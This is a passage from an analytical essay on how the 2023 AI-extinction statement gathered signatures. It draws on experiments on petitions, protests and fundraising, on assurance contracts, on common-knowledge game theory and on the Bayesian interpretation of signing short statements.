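Field experiments have tested a simpler part of the theory, whether people are more likely to take part when they learn that others have. In *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) asked 668 people to consider six online petitions on international issues, such as climate change, whaling and cluster bombs. A control group of 173 saw only the petitions. The other 495 also saw how many people had already signed. Each of them saw two petitions with more than a million signatures, two with between 100 and a million, and two with fewer than 100. The totals came from real petitions on the same issues.

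The control group was willing to sign 61.5% of the time. This rose to 66.7% when people saw a total above a million, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Middling totals raised it by 1.9 percentage points and small totals lowered it by 0.9, but both differences could be due to chance. The totals also made no significant difference to whether people donated part of their fee to the cause. Whether participants already agreed with the issue mattered more, and most of them did.

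So large numbers helped a little, but nothing like a cascade appeared. This seems discouraging for a list of 350 names, which falls in the middle range, but 350 names from one profession may mean more to a member of it than 350 strangers would to the general public, and Granovetter allowed thresholds to be either numbers or shares. Margetts and colleagues also did not show anyone a famous name or test fear of exposure, since participants gave their names and addresses only to show that they were willing to sign, and the researchers kept their choices anonymous.

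The effect of early support was much larger in a study of fundraising. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 fairly wealthy households in central Florida that had given to charity before. The letters asked for help buying $3,000 computers for a new environmental policy centre at a university. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and told each group that the centre had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost of that group's computer.

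| Already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

More than twice as many households gave when the centre had already raised two thirds of the money as when it had raised a tenth, and their gifts were more than twice as large. The increase in the number of givers was statistically significant when the share already raised went from 10% to 33%, but the further increase from 33% to 67% could have been chance.

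Half of the groups also heard that they would get their money back if they missed their target. This is a form of assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. The refund offer raised the total given by 21%, but it did not increase the number of people who gave.

Seed money, like an early signature, shows newcomers that somebody else has already committed. But it also reduces the amount still to raise. A household asked to help raise the last $1,000 might reasonably think its gift would decide whether the target was met, while one asked to help raise $2,700 might not. The 2023 statement had no target for a new signer to help reach, so the fundraising result probably overstates what early signatures can do.

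An experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite effect. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied 1,234 students before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked them whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants they thought would go. The day before, they told a random two thirds of the students the true share who planned to attend, 17%.

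Most of the students had guessed too low. When they learned the true figure, they expected a bigger turnout and became less likely to march. Those who had guessed too high came to expect a smaller turnout and became more likely to march. Granovetter's crowd works the opposite way, since each new rioter makes it easier for others to join. The result rests on a small number of marchers, since only 3% of the students, or fewer than 40 people, said afterwards that they had gone.

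Cantoni and colleagues suggested three reasons, some of which apply better to signing a statement than others. If a march needs a certain number of people to succeed, students may leave it to others once they think there will be enough. A researcher could similarly decide that a statement with Hinton's name on it does not need hers. But signing takes only a minute, so she gains much less by leaving it to others than a student who avoids a hot and possibly dangerous day of marching.

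The students also thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Signing a statement probably becomes safer as more people sign, because it is harder for an employer to punish 50 people than one. The last reason was that a student who joins a small march sends a stronger signal of commitment. This reason may apply to some signers, especially those who would enjoy being among the few who spoke up early, and they would become less interested in signing as the list grew.

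The Hong Kong result also did not hold for every political movement. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019) found that left-wing activists were more likely to take part when they expected more of their peers to do so, and that movements differed considerably in this. Cantoni and colleagues thought their result was most likely in long-running movements whose members can expect another chance to march, and that a large expected turnout might attract people to a one-off protest.

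Signing the 2023 statement was more like signing a petition than marching in Hong Kong. It took almost no time, it happened once, and other people's signatures could reduce the main risk for a nervous researcher. The petition experiment is therefore the better guide, and it found a positive but modest effect. The effect on AI researchers may have been larger, because the experiment's participants had nothing to fear from signing and so had little reason to wait for others to sign first. A researcher who expected ridicule would have had more reason to wait, if she could find out who had already signed.

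## Private collection and same-day publication

The Center for AI Safety collected signatures privately, starting with Hinton and a few others, then published the sentence and more than 350 names together on 30 May 2023. This meant nobody had to be the first public signatory, as somebody must be when a petition collects signatures on a page where anyone can see who has signed.

Someone still has to sign first when signatures are collected privately, but only the organisers and the people they tell will know who it was. The organisers can show each new invitee the names so far, which gives her the same information as a public list before anyone has a chance to mock her for signing. She learns less if they say only that "some prominent people" have signed. If she has second thoughts, she can also withdraw quietly before the release.

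Publishing all the names on one day also gives employers less time to react. If the names came out over a month, a company could talk to the first two employees who signed before a third had decided whether to sign.

### Sharing out the criticism

Suppose a warning about extinction attracts 700 hostile messages, however many people sign it. Someone who issues the warning alone receives all 700, while the average person on a list of 350 receives two.

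Critics don't spread their attention evenly, though. Popular Science attributed the warning to "Big Tech" in its headline and DW to "Top AI executives", although the list also included philosophers, climate scientists and a former astronaut. Meyer singled out Altman and Amodei. If the five best-known signers attract 500 of the 700 messages, they get 100 each, and the other 345 people average fewer than one each. Famous signers therefore protect the others partly by drawing criticism away from them.

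The total disapproval is unlikely to be fixed, because a list of famous people attracts far more attention than a lone postdoc with a blog. Sharing the disapproval also works better against strangers than against colleagues. A head of department who thinks the subject is silly may know only one of the 350 signers, and that signer will get all of his disapproval.

Signatories' positions also varied by employer. The Center for AI Safety's page, which includes people who signed after the release, lists at least 30 people from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive. It also lists a research scientist at Meta AI and a marketing director at Meta, whose leaders had not signed. Inside Meta, the research scientist's share of any criticism may have been closer to C/2 than to C/350.

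### How an assurance contract works

Private collection protects signatories better if the organiser also promises not to publish the list unless enough people sign. Signing would then be an assurance contract, like the refund offer in the Florida fundraising experiment. Economists have studied such contracts as a way to fund public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a dike at least six feet high to stop a flood; anything lower is useless. Each person can help or stay at home, and the mayor can change the rules about when work begins. The table gives the payoff to one townsperson.

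| Rule | Her choice | If the others stay at home | If the others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| No promise | Help | −100 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | Help | 0 | 900 |

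Without a promise, she does better staying at home whatever the others do. If they stay at home, helping wastes 100 units of effort, and if they build the dike, she saves 50 by not helping. If the mayor promises to start only when enough people come, she no longer risks wasting her effort, but she can still leave the work to others. If he requires everyone to come, she can't leave it to them, because the dike won't be built without her.

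Here, the wasted effort is the embarrassment of being one of only three signatories. A promise to publish only a long list would remove that risk, but people would still be tempted to leave signing to others.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a version in which people choose how much to give and get their money back if the total is too low. Suppose a streetlight costs $600 and is worth $300 to each of three neighbours, who each offer $200. If one of them offers a dollar less, all three get their money back and he loses the $100 he would have gained from the light, so nobody has a reason to cut his offer. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, under certain assumptions about how people play the game, they always end up buying the light if it is worth its cost.

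Their proof also assumes that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else, which they called a very strong assumption. That assumption fits particularly badly here, since the Center was trying to reach people who didn't know who else was worried.

Tabarrok also pointed out that even when the mayor insists on everyone, the town can get stuck with nobody helping. If walking to the town hall takes a little effort, anyone who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too, so if everyone expects this, nobody goes.

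Tabarrok's solution was to pay people who accept the contract if too few others do. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) describes a donor who would pay $80 towards something worth $100 to him. If the project goes ahead, he gains $20, and if it fails, he gets his money back with a bonus, so he gains by agreeing whatever he expects the others to do. *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that the method has worked in laboratory experiments Tabarrok ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

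An offer to pay signers only if their names never came out would be awkward to use for an open letter, because a journalist who heard about it could still report that the organiser had offered them money to sign.

### What the Center promised

A promise without a bonus could still bring in many more signatures. In the earlier example with ten candidates, only two people joined the early signer on the longer text, for a total of three signatures. Suppose the organiser had promised to publish only if she had at least six. The early signer and the five candidates with thresholds of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 could then all sign, because each would appear with at least five others. The organiser could tell the remaining candidates that she had six names, and they would join one by one until she had eleven.

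But the promise makes the campaign more fragile. If one of those first six people were on holiday, the organiser would have five names and could publish none, whereas without the promise she could have published at least two.

The Center for AI Safety does not appear to have promised a minimum number of signatures. Roose doesn't mention one, and neither does the Center in its press release or on the statement's page, where it tells signers only to expect a verification email and a small delay. The 2023 campaign therefore resembled an assurance contract but was not one.

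Invitees may not have needed a formal promise that the Center would wait for more names, because announcing a global warning from six people would have embarrassed it. Hinton and Bengio had little to lose from a short list, but a junior employee who had never heard of the Center would have had to trust its judgment about how many names were enough.

### False signatures on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute had also planned a coordinated release for its pause letter. It gave journalists the text under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. But someone shared the letter on social media early, and the institute said that people had "maliciously" added false names before it was ready.

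Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre of the Institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that his team had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name was added the next day. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that others had impersonated Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

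False names are a serious problem if people look at the list before deciding whether to sign. An OpenAI employee who saw Altman's name might have thought it was safe to add her own, and then discovered that she was publicly criticising her boss. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it", although the signatures of Elon Musk and many other famous people were genuine.

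The Future of Life Institute stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up on verifying them. It now marks a signature as verified if it has contacted the person directly or the person has publicly declared that they signed. It also checks email addresses and has staff review the names.

Private collection made this kind of prank harder, because the Center could approach many of its signatories itself. It said in its press release that it had verified everyone by email or personal contact. But after the release anyone could fill in the form on its website, which gave the Center much the same problem as the Institute. One of the people helping the organisers explained online that signers had to confirm through their work email, and that some had missed the message until the team made it more noticeable. The team was also unsure whether some of the email addresses belonged to the people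 named.

A work address is good evidence of identity, but it may put off someone who is hiding her opinion from her employer.

### Who should be on the list

The Center did not aim to publish every genuine signature. The same helper wrote that the statement would have "greater authority (and coordination value)" if all the names were above a certain bar, and that deciding who met it took time.

There is a good case for setting a bar for signatories. A politician can look through 350 names and recognise some of them, but nobody reads 30,000. A critic can also make a long list look ridiculous by picking out its least impressive names. An invitee who cares about her reputation may be more willing to sign if she knows the other signatories are respectable.

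The helper didn't say how high the bar was. The Center's page labels nearly all of the signatories either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a professor of art at Wright State University and an assistant professor of health and exercise science at Kean University, so a university post in any subject seems to have been enough. These two professors seem unlikely to have given a warning about AI more authority than a doctoral student in machine learning would have.

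Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained in a comment on the announcement that the Center seemed to have published no new signatures since at least a day before the release. If the statement was meant to help people who had kept quiet about AI risk find one another, he wrote, academics needed to know who had signed at their own institutions. He thought it "unlikely that most people will find collaborators in Hinton, Russell or Hassabis."

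He was also annoyed on behalf of people who had persuaded someone well known in their field to sign and then couldn't find the name on the list. He said this was the second such effort to lack the basic ability to process signatures, and offered to help future organisers find volunteers.

The helper replied that the Center had already added some names and would publish the other noteworthy ones within days. He acknowledged that it might have needed more staff. Kulveit welcomed the additions but still thought the Center should have had more people ready for the first rush.

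I think Kulveit was right about what would help a worried lecturer, though the organisers were probably right about what would impress a minister. The list now helps some lecturers much more than others. At least a dozen signatories list the University of Toronto as their affiliation, so a worried researcher there could easily find someone to talk to, but many other universities have only one signatory. The clusters may also have formed because colleagues passed the invitation to one another, in which case people in less connected departments would have been less likely to hear about it in time.

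The Center could have served both audiences by putting famous people at the top and everyone else in a list searchable by institution. Verifying the extra names would have taken more work, but volunteers could have done much of it.

### Leaks, refusals and fading attention

Organisers who spend longer collecting names in private can offer each person more co-signatories, but they have to trust more people with the secret. If each invitee independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the text, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 invitees and 83% with 350. These figures are only illustrative, and a circle of friends might be much more discreet. If the text leaks when the organiser has only five names, those five people share all the criticism.

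An invitee can also refuse to sign and use the advance notice to prepare criticism for the day of release. The organiser can ask for discretion but can hardly demand that someone who disagrees stay silent. This risk gives the organiser a reason not to invite likely critics, so the final list makes the field look more unanimous than it is.

The release can also put people who didn't sign in an awkward position. The Center noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed, and Meyer thought it did so "pointedly". Neither the Center nor Meyer says whether the Center had invited them. Drawing attention to missing names might push some people to sign, but it could also make opponents more determined.

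Publishing everything at once also concentrates the news coverage on one day, and Kulveit warned that attention would "drop fast". A researcher who first read about the statement on 30 May and signed that evening had to wait for the Center to check her name. By the time it appeared, colleagues who had searched the list for people from their university on the first day might not look again.

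## How publication creates common knowledge

By the spring of 2023, a researcher who had read the surveys could have guessed that several of her colleagues worried about extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety could have confirmed this by privately emailing her the names of the 350 people who had signed its sentence. Publishing the list gave her the same names, but it also let her know that her colleagues could see them, and that they knew she could too.

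In *Rational Ritual* (2001), a book about why societies hold public ceremonies, the game theorist Michael Chwe compares two ways of emailing the same message to a group. Recipients in the "cc" field can see who else received it, while the "bcc" field hides recipients from one another. Chwe quotes a woman who planned to use bcc the next time she announced a change of address but not for party invitations, because guests like to see who else is coming. Similarly, a researcher wondering whether to talk about extinction at work would probably like to know who else is concerned about it.

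### Knowing what others know

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. The economist Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976. In Aumann's version, a person knows a claim if it is true in every possibility her information leaves open.

Suppose that seven people in a department are worried about extinction. Ana, Ben and Carla have each heard a vague rumour about the number. Ana's rumour narrows it to between 6 and 8, Ben's to between 7 and 9, and Carla's to between 5 and 7. With a different number they would have heard different ranges, and all three know how the ranges run:

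| Person | Ranges she or he might hear |
|---|---|
| Ana | 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, 9–11 |
| Ben | 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 |
| Carla | 0–1, 2–4, 5–7, 8–10 |

Ana, Ben and Carla would like to write a joint letter if at least three people are worried. Each is sure that at least three are, and sure that the other two are sure. Carla, for example, thinks the number could be as low as 5. If it were 5, Ana would have heard "3 to 5" and Ben "4 to 6", so both would be sure that at least three people are worried.

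But Carla does not know that Ana knows that Ben knows that at least three people are worried. For all Carla knows, the number is 5 and Ana has heard "3 to 5". Ana would then think the number could be 3, in which case Ben would have heard "1 to 3" and would not be sure that at least three people are worried.

If 50 people were worried, the three could go through many more steps before reaching this point, but they would still reach it. Under Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge only if it is true everywhere in the set formed by joining all the ranges that overlap. Here that set includes zero, so it is not common knowledge that even one person is worried. If the head of department announced the exact number with all three in the room, that number would become common knowledge.

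### Why confirmations are never enough

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that Carla's difficulty can matter a great deal in theory, however many steps of "I know that you know" people have already reached. The difficulty seems remote because nobody plans a letter by thinking about what Ana thinks Ben knows.

In a version of his game, Ana and Ben now work at rival companies and want to criticise the industry on the same day. Half of all days are good for this and half are bad. If both speak on a good day, each gains 100. Anyone who speaks alone, or on a bad day, loses 150, and anyone who stays quiet neither gains nor loses. Only Ana can tell which kind of day it is. On a good day her computer automatically emails Ben's, his computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when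 one does. Ana and Ben can each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

If Ben hears nothing, he can be 99% sure that it is a bad day, so he stays quiet. Suppose Ana's computer has sent one message and had no reply. Either her message got lost (50.25% likely) or Ben's reply did (49.75%). The first is more likely because Ben's reply could get lost only if her message had arrived. Even if Ben would speak after receiving a message, Ana would lose about 26 on average by speaking, so she stays quiet.

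If Ben's computer sent a confirmation and received no reply, he faces the same odds about whether it arrived. He knows that Ana will stay quiet if it didn't, so he stays quiet too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so they never speak, even when both know that the day is good and each knows that the other knows.

The result depends on the payoffs. If someone who spoke alone lost only 50, Ana could take the risk after her first message, because she would gain about 25 on average as long as Ben spoke whenever he received a message.

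Real people also seem much less cautious than Ana and Ben. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested 802 people on a similar problem. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet for coffee in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both get a penalty that can be hundreds of times larger than if they had met.

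Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because her colleague may be arriving at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then worry that his colleague will arrive at 8:50 and reason this way, and the same logic applies to each earlier bus, back to the first. Participants still tried to meet, even after being penalized for earlier failures. Most were online workers playing for small bonuses, and the rest were students playing for no money. A researcher with a career at stake might be slower to assume that one exchange of emails with a friend was enough.

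### When near-certainty is enough

People seldom need to be completely certain of each other to coordinate. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition than common knowledge, called common *p*-belief, in which *p* is a probability. Something is common 90%-belief if everyone thinks it at least 90% likely, everyone thinks it at least 90% likely that everyone does, and so on. *Beyond unison*, an article about people making music together, sums up the result by saying that when *p* is close to 1, people can behave roughly as they would with common knowledge.

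In the email example, Ana should speak if she is at least 60% sure that Ben will, since a 60% chance of gaining 100 balances a 40% chance of losing 150. Common 60%-belief would therefore be enough. The emails can't create even that, because whoever sent the last message is always slightly less than 50% sure that it arrived, although 99% of messages get through.

A newspaper story does much better. Suppose 95% of people in the field see it, independently of one another, and everyone in the field knows this. If Ana has seen the story, she can be 95% sure that Ben has too, and that he is equally sure about her. If both plan to speak after seeing it, she gains 87.5 on average.

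The larger the group, the less sure Ana can be that everyone in it has seen the story. With nine colleagues she would be only 63% sure, and with a whole profession she could be sure that some had missed it. But she rarely needs all of them. How sure she has to be depends mainly on what she could lose. If she would lose 900 by speaking alone instead of 150, she would need to be 90% sure of Ben, and if she would lose 9,900, she would need to be 99% sure. So a junior employee may need a much more public event than a retired professor, who has less to lose.

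### Friends who know one another

Small groups can also create common knowledge without newspapers, depending on who is friends with whom. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), Chwe modelled people who tell their friends whether they are willing to take part in something before anyone decides. *Rational Ritual* has an example with four willing people, each of whom will act only if at least two of the others do.

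Suppose their friendships form a square. Ana and Carla are each friends with Ben and Diego, but Ana and Carla do not know each other, and neither do Ben and Diego. Ana knows that she, Ben and Diego are willing, which makes three, but she knows nothing about Carla. If Carla were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ana, and he would stay at home. Ana can't count on Ben, or on Diego for the same reason, so she stays at home. The others reason in the same way, so nobody acts, although each knows that enough people are willing.

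Now suppose that Ana is friends with Carla instead of Diego. Ana, Ben and Carla all know one another, and Diego knows only Carla. There are still four friendships, but Ana, Ben and Carla each know that the other two know about all three of them, so they act and Diego does not.

Three worried people in one laboratory are like the triangle. A postdoc whose worried friends in Montreal and London have never met each other is closer to the square. Chwe uses this difference to explain a puzzle about the 1964 Freedom Summer, when volunteers went to Mississippi to support civil rights. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that applicants with a close friend among the other potential volunteers were more likely to go, but having an acquaintance among them made no difference. Acquaintances spread news more widely, but close friends are more likely to have friends in common. Close friends may also be more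 persuasive, as McAdam thought.

In the 2000 model, networks help people coordinate in exactly two ways. They tell later joiners about earlier ones, and they create common knowledge among people who join at the same stage. Collecting signatures privately for the 2023 statement could do the first, if the organisers showed each invitee the names so far. But the fortieth person to sign might not have known that the forty-first had signed. When the Center published the list, all the signatories could see one another's names and know that the others could see them too.

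### Bread, computers and a shark

Chwe argues that rallies, ceremonies and mass advertising work partly because everyone in the audience can see, or at least assume, that others are watching. Governments that fear protest try to avoid such events. Egypt kept the price of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots broke out. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each family could notice that its own loaf had changed but could not tell how many others had noticed.

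In January 1984, Apple advertised the new Macintosh computer during the Super Bowl, the most watched programme on American television. Macintosh owners could easily exchange data only with one another, so nobody wanted to be the only buyer. Because the advertisement ran during the Super Bowl, viewers who learned about the computer also knew that millions of other people had learned about it. Michael Chwe found that popular programmes charge advertisers more per viewer, and that companies whose products depend on other buyers tend to pay the premium.

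Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and the author of *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), thinks that people can sometimes coordinate without literal common knowledge if one option stands out. His example was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, which took place on Sunday 3 September 1967. He told Yascha Mounk that it happened at midnight on 31 December 1969, a date that "popped out of the calendar". The real date doesn't stand out, so drivers probably coordinated mainly through the announcements beforehand, which Pinker also mentioned.

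The form of a message can matter as well as the size of its audience. Chwe compares the newspaper advertisements for two 1975 films, one for *Jaws* that showed a huge shark about to eat a swimmer and one for *Nashville* that showed 24 characters on the back of a denim jacket. He argues that a single striking image creates common knowledge more easily, because each reader can expect others to have seen the same thing in it. The 22-word statement had a similar advantage over the 600-word pause letter. Newspapers could print the statement in full, so readers of different papers had read the same text. A reporter covering the letter had to choose what to quote, so someone who remembered the passage about "nonhuman minds" could not assume that a colleague had read it.

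Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out". An example from Chwe shows why coming out can matter even when everyone already knows. A lesbian accountant was sure that her boss knew she was gay and that he did not want to talk about it. She and her partner hosted drinks for the firm before an evening at the theatre, but her partner then stayed at home and the accountant went with a male escort. Everyone knew she was gay but acted as though they did not. If the two women had gone together, her colleagues would have learned nothing new about her, but they could no longer have pretended not to know.

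### What people could take for granted after 30 May

The New York Times and the Associated Press covered the statement the day it was released, and many other outlets followed. A signer could reasonably assume that colleagues, managers and officials who kept up with AI had heard about it and seen at least the most famous names, and those people could assume the same about one another.

This common knowledge could have strengthened the protection that famous signers gave to the others. Suppose a head of department had learned privately that Hinton feared extinction. He could still joke about "doomers" at lunch if he thought nobody else at the table knew. After 30 May, he would have to assume that they knew, and that they expected him to know too.

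Publication made it common knowledge that certain named people had signed a particular sentence, but not what their probabilities, reasons or preferred policies were. The sentence left those out, and the signers disagreed about them. The Center for AI Safety had hoped for slightly more, that it would become common knowledge that these people "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". But a cynic could accept that Altman had signed and still think that he was advertising his company. Readers had to infer whether the signers were sincere, and they knew that other readers might infer something else.

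Common knowledge was also much weaker further down the list, since most news stories had room for perhaps a dozen names. Anyone could find a little-known postdoc on the Center's page, but she could not tell which of her colleagues had scrolled that far. *Beyond unison* distinguishes information that everyone could perceive from information that each person knows the others have perceived, and her signature was the first kind. Her head of department might have seen it and decided not to mention it, which would put her in much the same position as the accountant.

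The list did not identify people who agreed with the sentence but had not signed it. A worried researcher who read the list on 30 May learned who had signed, but the signers still did not know that she agreed with them.

### Loudspeakers and private corrections

Experiments have tested whether people behave differently when they have common knowledge. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, paired people online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to earn more by making hot dogs and buns together, which paid off only if both chose to.

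The researchers varied what players knew about a chance to earn more by working together. Some knew about the chance but not whether their partner did. Others also knew that their partner knew, and some of these knew that their partner knew that they knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the chance to everybody. Thomas reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% tried to work together when they knew only about the chance, about 50% when they knew something about their partner's knowledge, and 85% after the announcement.

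The increase from 50% to 85% is the best evidence that a public announcement adds something to private messages. Still, half of the players took the risk without one, which fits the behaviour of the canteen players. The butchers and bakers were also deciding how to make a little more money, and they didn't risk ridicule for trying. Thomas thought the idea extended to taboos, where, as he put it, "even though everyone may think it, you can't say it".

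Chwe, following Lewis, suggests that a loudspeaker can make so much difference without anyone having to hold an infinite series of thoughts in their head. When two people make eye contact, both know that they are making eye contact, and the rest of the series follows from that.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people draw this conclusion. In one story, Edward and his neighbour Sally saw a car crash while gardening together. In another version, Edward saw the crash alone, and Sally's roommate told her about it and that Edward had seen it. Participants then saw a nearly unreadable sentence with 18 layers of Sally knowing that Edward was aware that Sally realised, and so on. When the neighbours had watched the crash together, 63% of the 60 participants agreed that Edward and Sally knew such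 things however many layers there were. Only 23% agreed when Sally knew that Edward knew about the crash but he didn't know that she did.

A second study used cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards could see each other, 90% of participants attributed common knowledge to them, compared with 18% when each saw the spill without seeing the other. People therefore seem to infer common knowledge from public events, although a minority also assume it where there is none. Both studies were small, and neither tested whether people act on these beliefs. Pinker also co-wrote the 2014 study, so this support comes largely from one group of researchers.

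Evidence that public announcements may not always be necessary comes from Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 92% also guessed too low, and *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a largely similar pattern among male and female students at King Saud University.

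The researchers then told a random half of the men in Riyadh the true figure for their session. Each man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would help her find work. Of the men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with about 32% of those who had. When the researchers phoned three to five months later, 6% of the men who had not seen the figure said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16% of those who had. The share whose wives had interviewed for such a job was 1% in the first group and about 6% in the second. The researchers could not detect a difference in how many wives had a job outside the home, and about a quarter of the men dropped out before the follow-up.

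Bursztyn and colleagues gave the correction privately. The men saw the charts on their own phones, and every other chair faced the back of the room so that neighbours could not read each other's screens. A man who saw the figure learned what the others thought but had no particular reason to believe they had learned it too. The men knew an average of 15 of the other 29, and they may have talked about it later. But each man chose between the gift card and the service before leaving the room, so later conversations can't explain those choices.

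The researchers tested the idea again with about 300 women looking for temporary work as interviewers, who could phone people from home or interview them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The recruiting company again made the correction privately, telling a random group of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, and the share who chose the malls rose from 18% to 33%.

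Learning what others privately think can change behaviour without common knowledge. A Saudi man who feared his neighbours' disapproval could let his wife take a job once he learned that most of them did not disapprove, whether or not anyone else did the same. Some AI researchers may have been in a similar position. If a researcher feared only that her colleagues would think less of her, an email with the results of a survey of her department might have reassured her. But if she feared that her employer would punish her unless others spoke up too, she also had to know that they would, and they had to know the same about her.

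## What a signature on a short statement tells others

Readers who found a colleague's name on the list in May 2023 could not be sure that the colleague was worried about extinction. The Center for AI Safety had made the statement easy for worried people to sign by leaving out almost everything they might disagree about. This also made it easier for people who were not very worried to sign, so readers could infer less from each signature about what the signer thought.

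### A thousand researchers and two texts

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and half of them, the believers, think extinction from AI is a real possibility. An organiser can send them either a specific text, with a list of claims and demands, or a short, vague one. If she sends the specific text, 30% of the believers sign, and so do 2% of the others, perhaps because they like one of the demands. If she sends the short text, 60% of the believers and 20% of the others sign. All these numbers are imaginary.

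| | Specific text | Short text |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who sign | 150 | 300 |
| Others who sign | 10 | 100 |
| All signers | 160 | 400 |
| Believers as a share of signers | 94% | 75% |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who signed is a believer:

P(believer | signed) = P(signed | believer) × P(believer) / P(signed)

The probability that a signer is a believer is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 75%, for the short text and 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.16, or about 94%, for the specific text. Twice as many believers sign the short text, but so do 100 people who do not share their view.

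A worried researcher looking for allies would probably prefer the short text, even though one in four of the signers she approached would not be a believer. Signatures on the short text also distinguish believers from the rest of the field more accurately. Someone who assumed that every signer was a believer and nobody else was would be right about 700 people with the short text and 640 with the specific one, because the specific text leaves 350 believers off the list.

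In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, recalled declining to sign the pause letter because he thought it deeply flawed. He complained that people had used the letter for years to claim that anyone worried about future AI must have wanted that particular pause.

A signature on the specific text is better evidence of what the signer thinks, especially for someone who starts out sceptical. Suppose a politician assumes that only a tenth of researchers are believers. If the signing rates are the same, he should put the chance that a signer is a believer at 63% with the specific text and 25% with the short one. The surveys of researchers suggest that a tenth is too low.

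The number of signatures can also mislead a reader. If none of the 1,000 researchers were worried about extinction, 200 would still sign the short text and 20 would sign the specific one. To interpret the total, the reader would need to know how many people the organiser asked and how readily unworried people sign such statements, but the Center's list contains only the people who agreed to sign.

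The specific text loses its advantage if people sign it without agreeing with it, as several signatories of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec they had done. If 10% of the unworried researchers signed it instead of 2%, believers would make up 75% of its signers, the same share as for the short text, but it would have half as many signers.

### How Schneier came to sign

At least one famous signatory of the 2023 statement did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. Schneier said so in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post published two days after the statement's release. He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and he had believed that this was what the statement meant.

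He had recently given a talk arguing that humanity's technologies were becoming too powerful for its systems of government. He had listed AI with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as technologies that badly designed incentives and hacking could make catastrophic. When he read the statement, he thought he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket". He reasoned that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, since that was "a really low bar". Then he saw headlines about extinction in the New York Times and on the BBC, and wrote that he should have focused on the word "extinction" instead of the comparisons.

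Schneier was careless, but his mistake is easy to understand. Most people expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to leave survivors, so someone who starts from those examples may imagine an AI disaster of about the same size. The comparison also matched a real concern of his. In the blog post he repeated a warning from his 2018 book that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and that a single flaw can expose every system of the same type. But in the same book he called fear of AI "a mirror of our own society".

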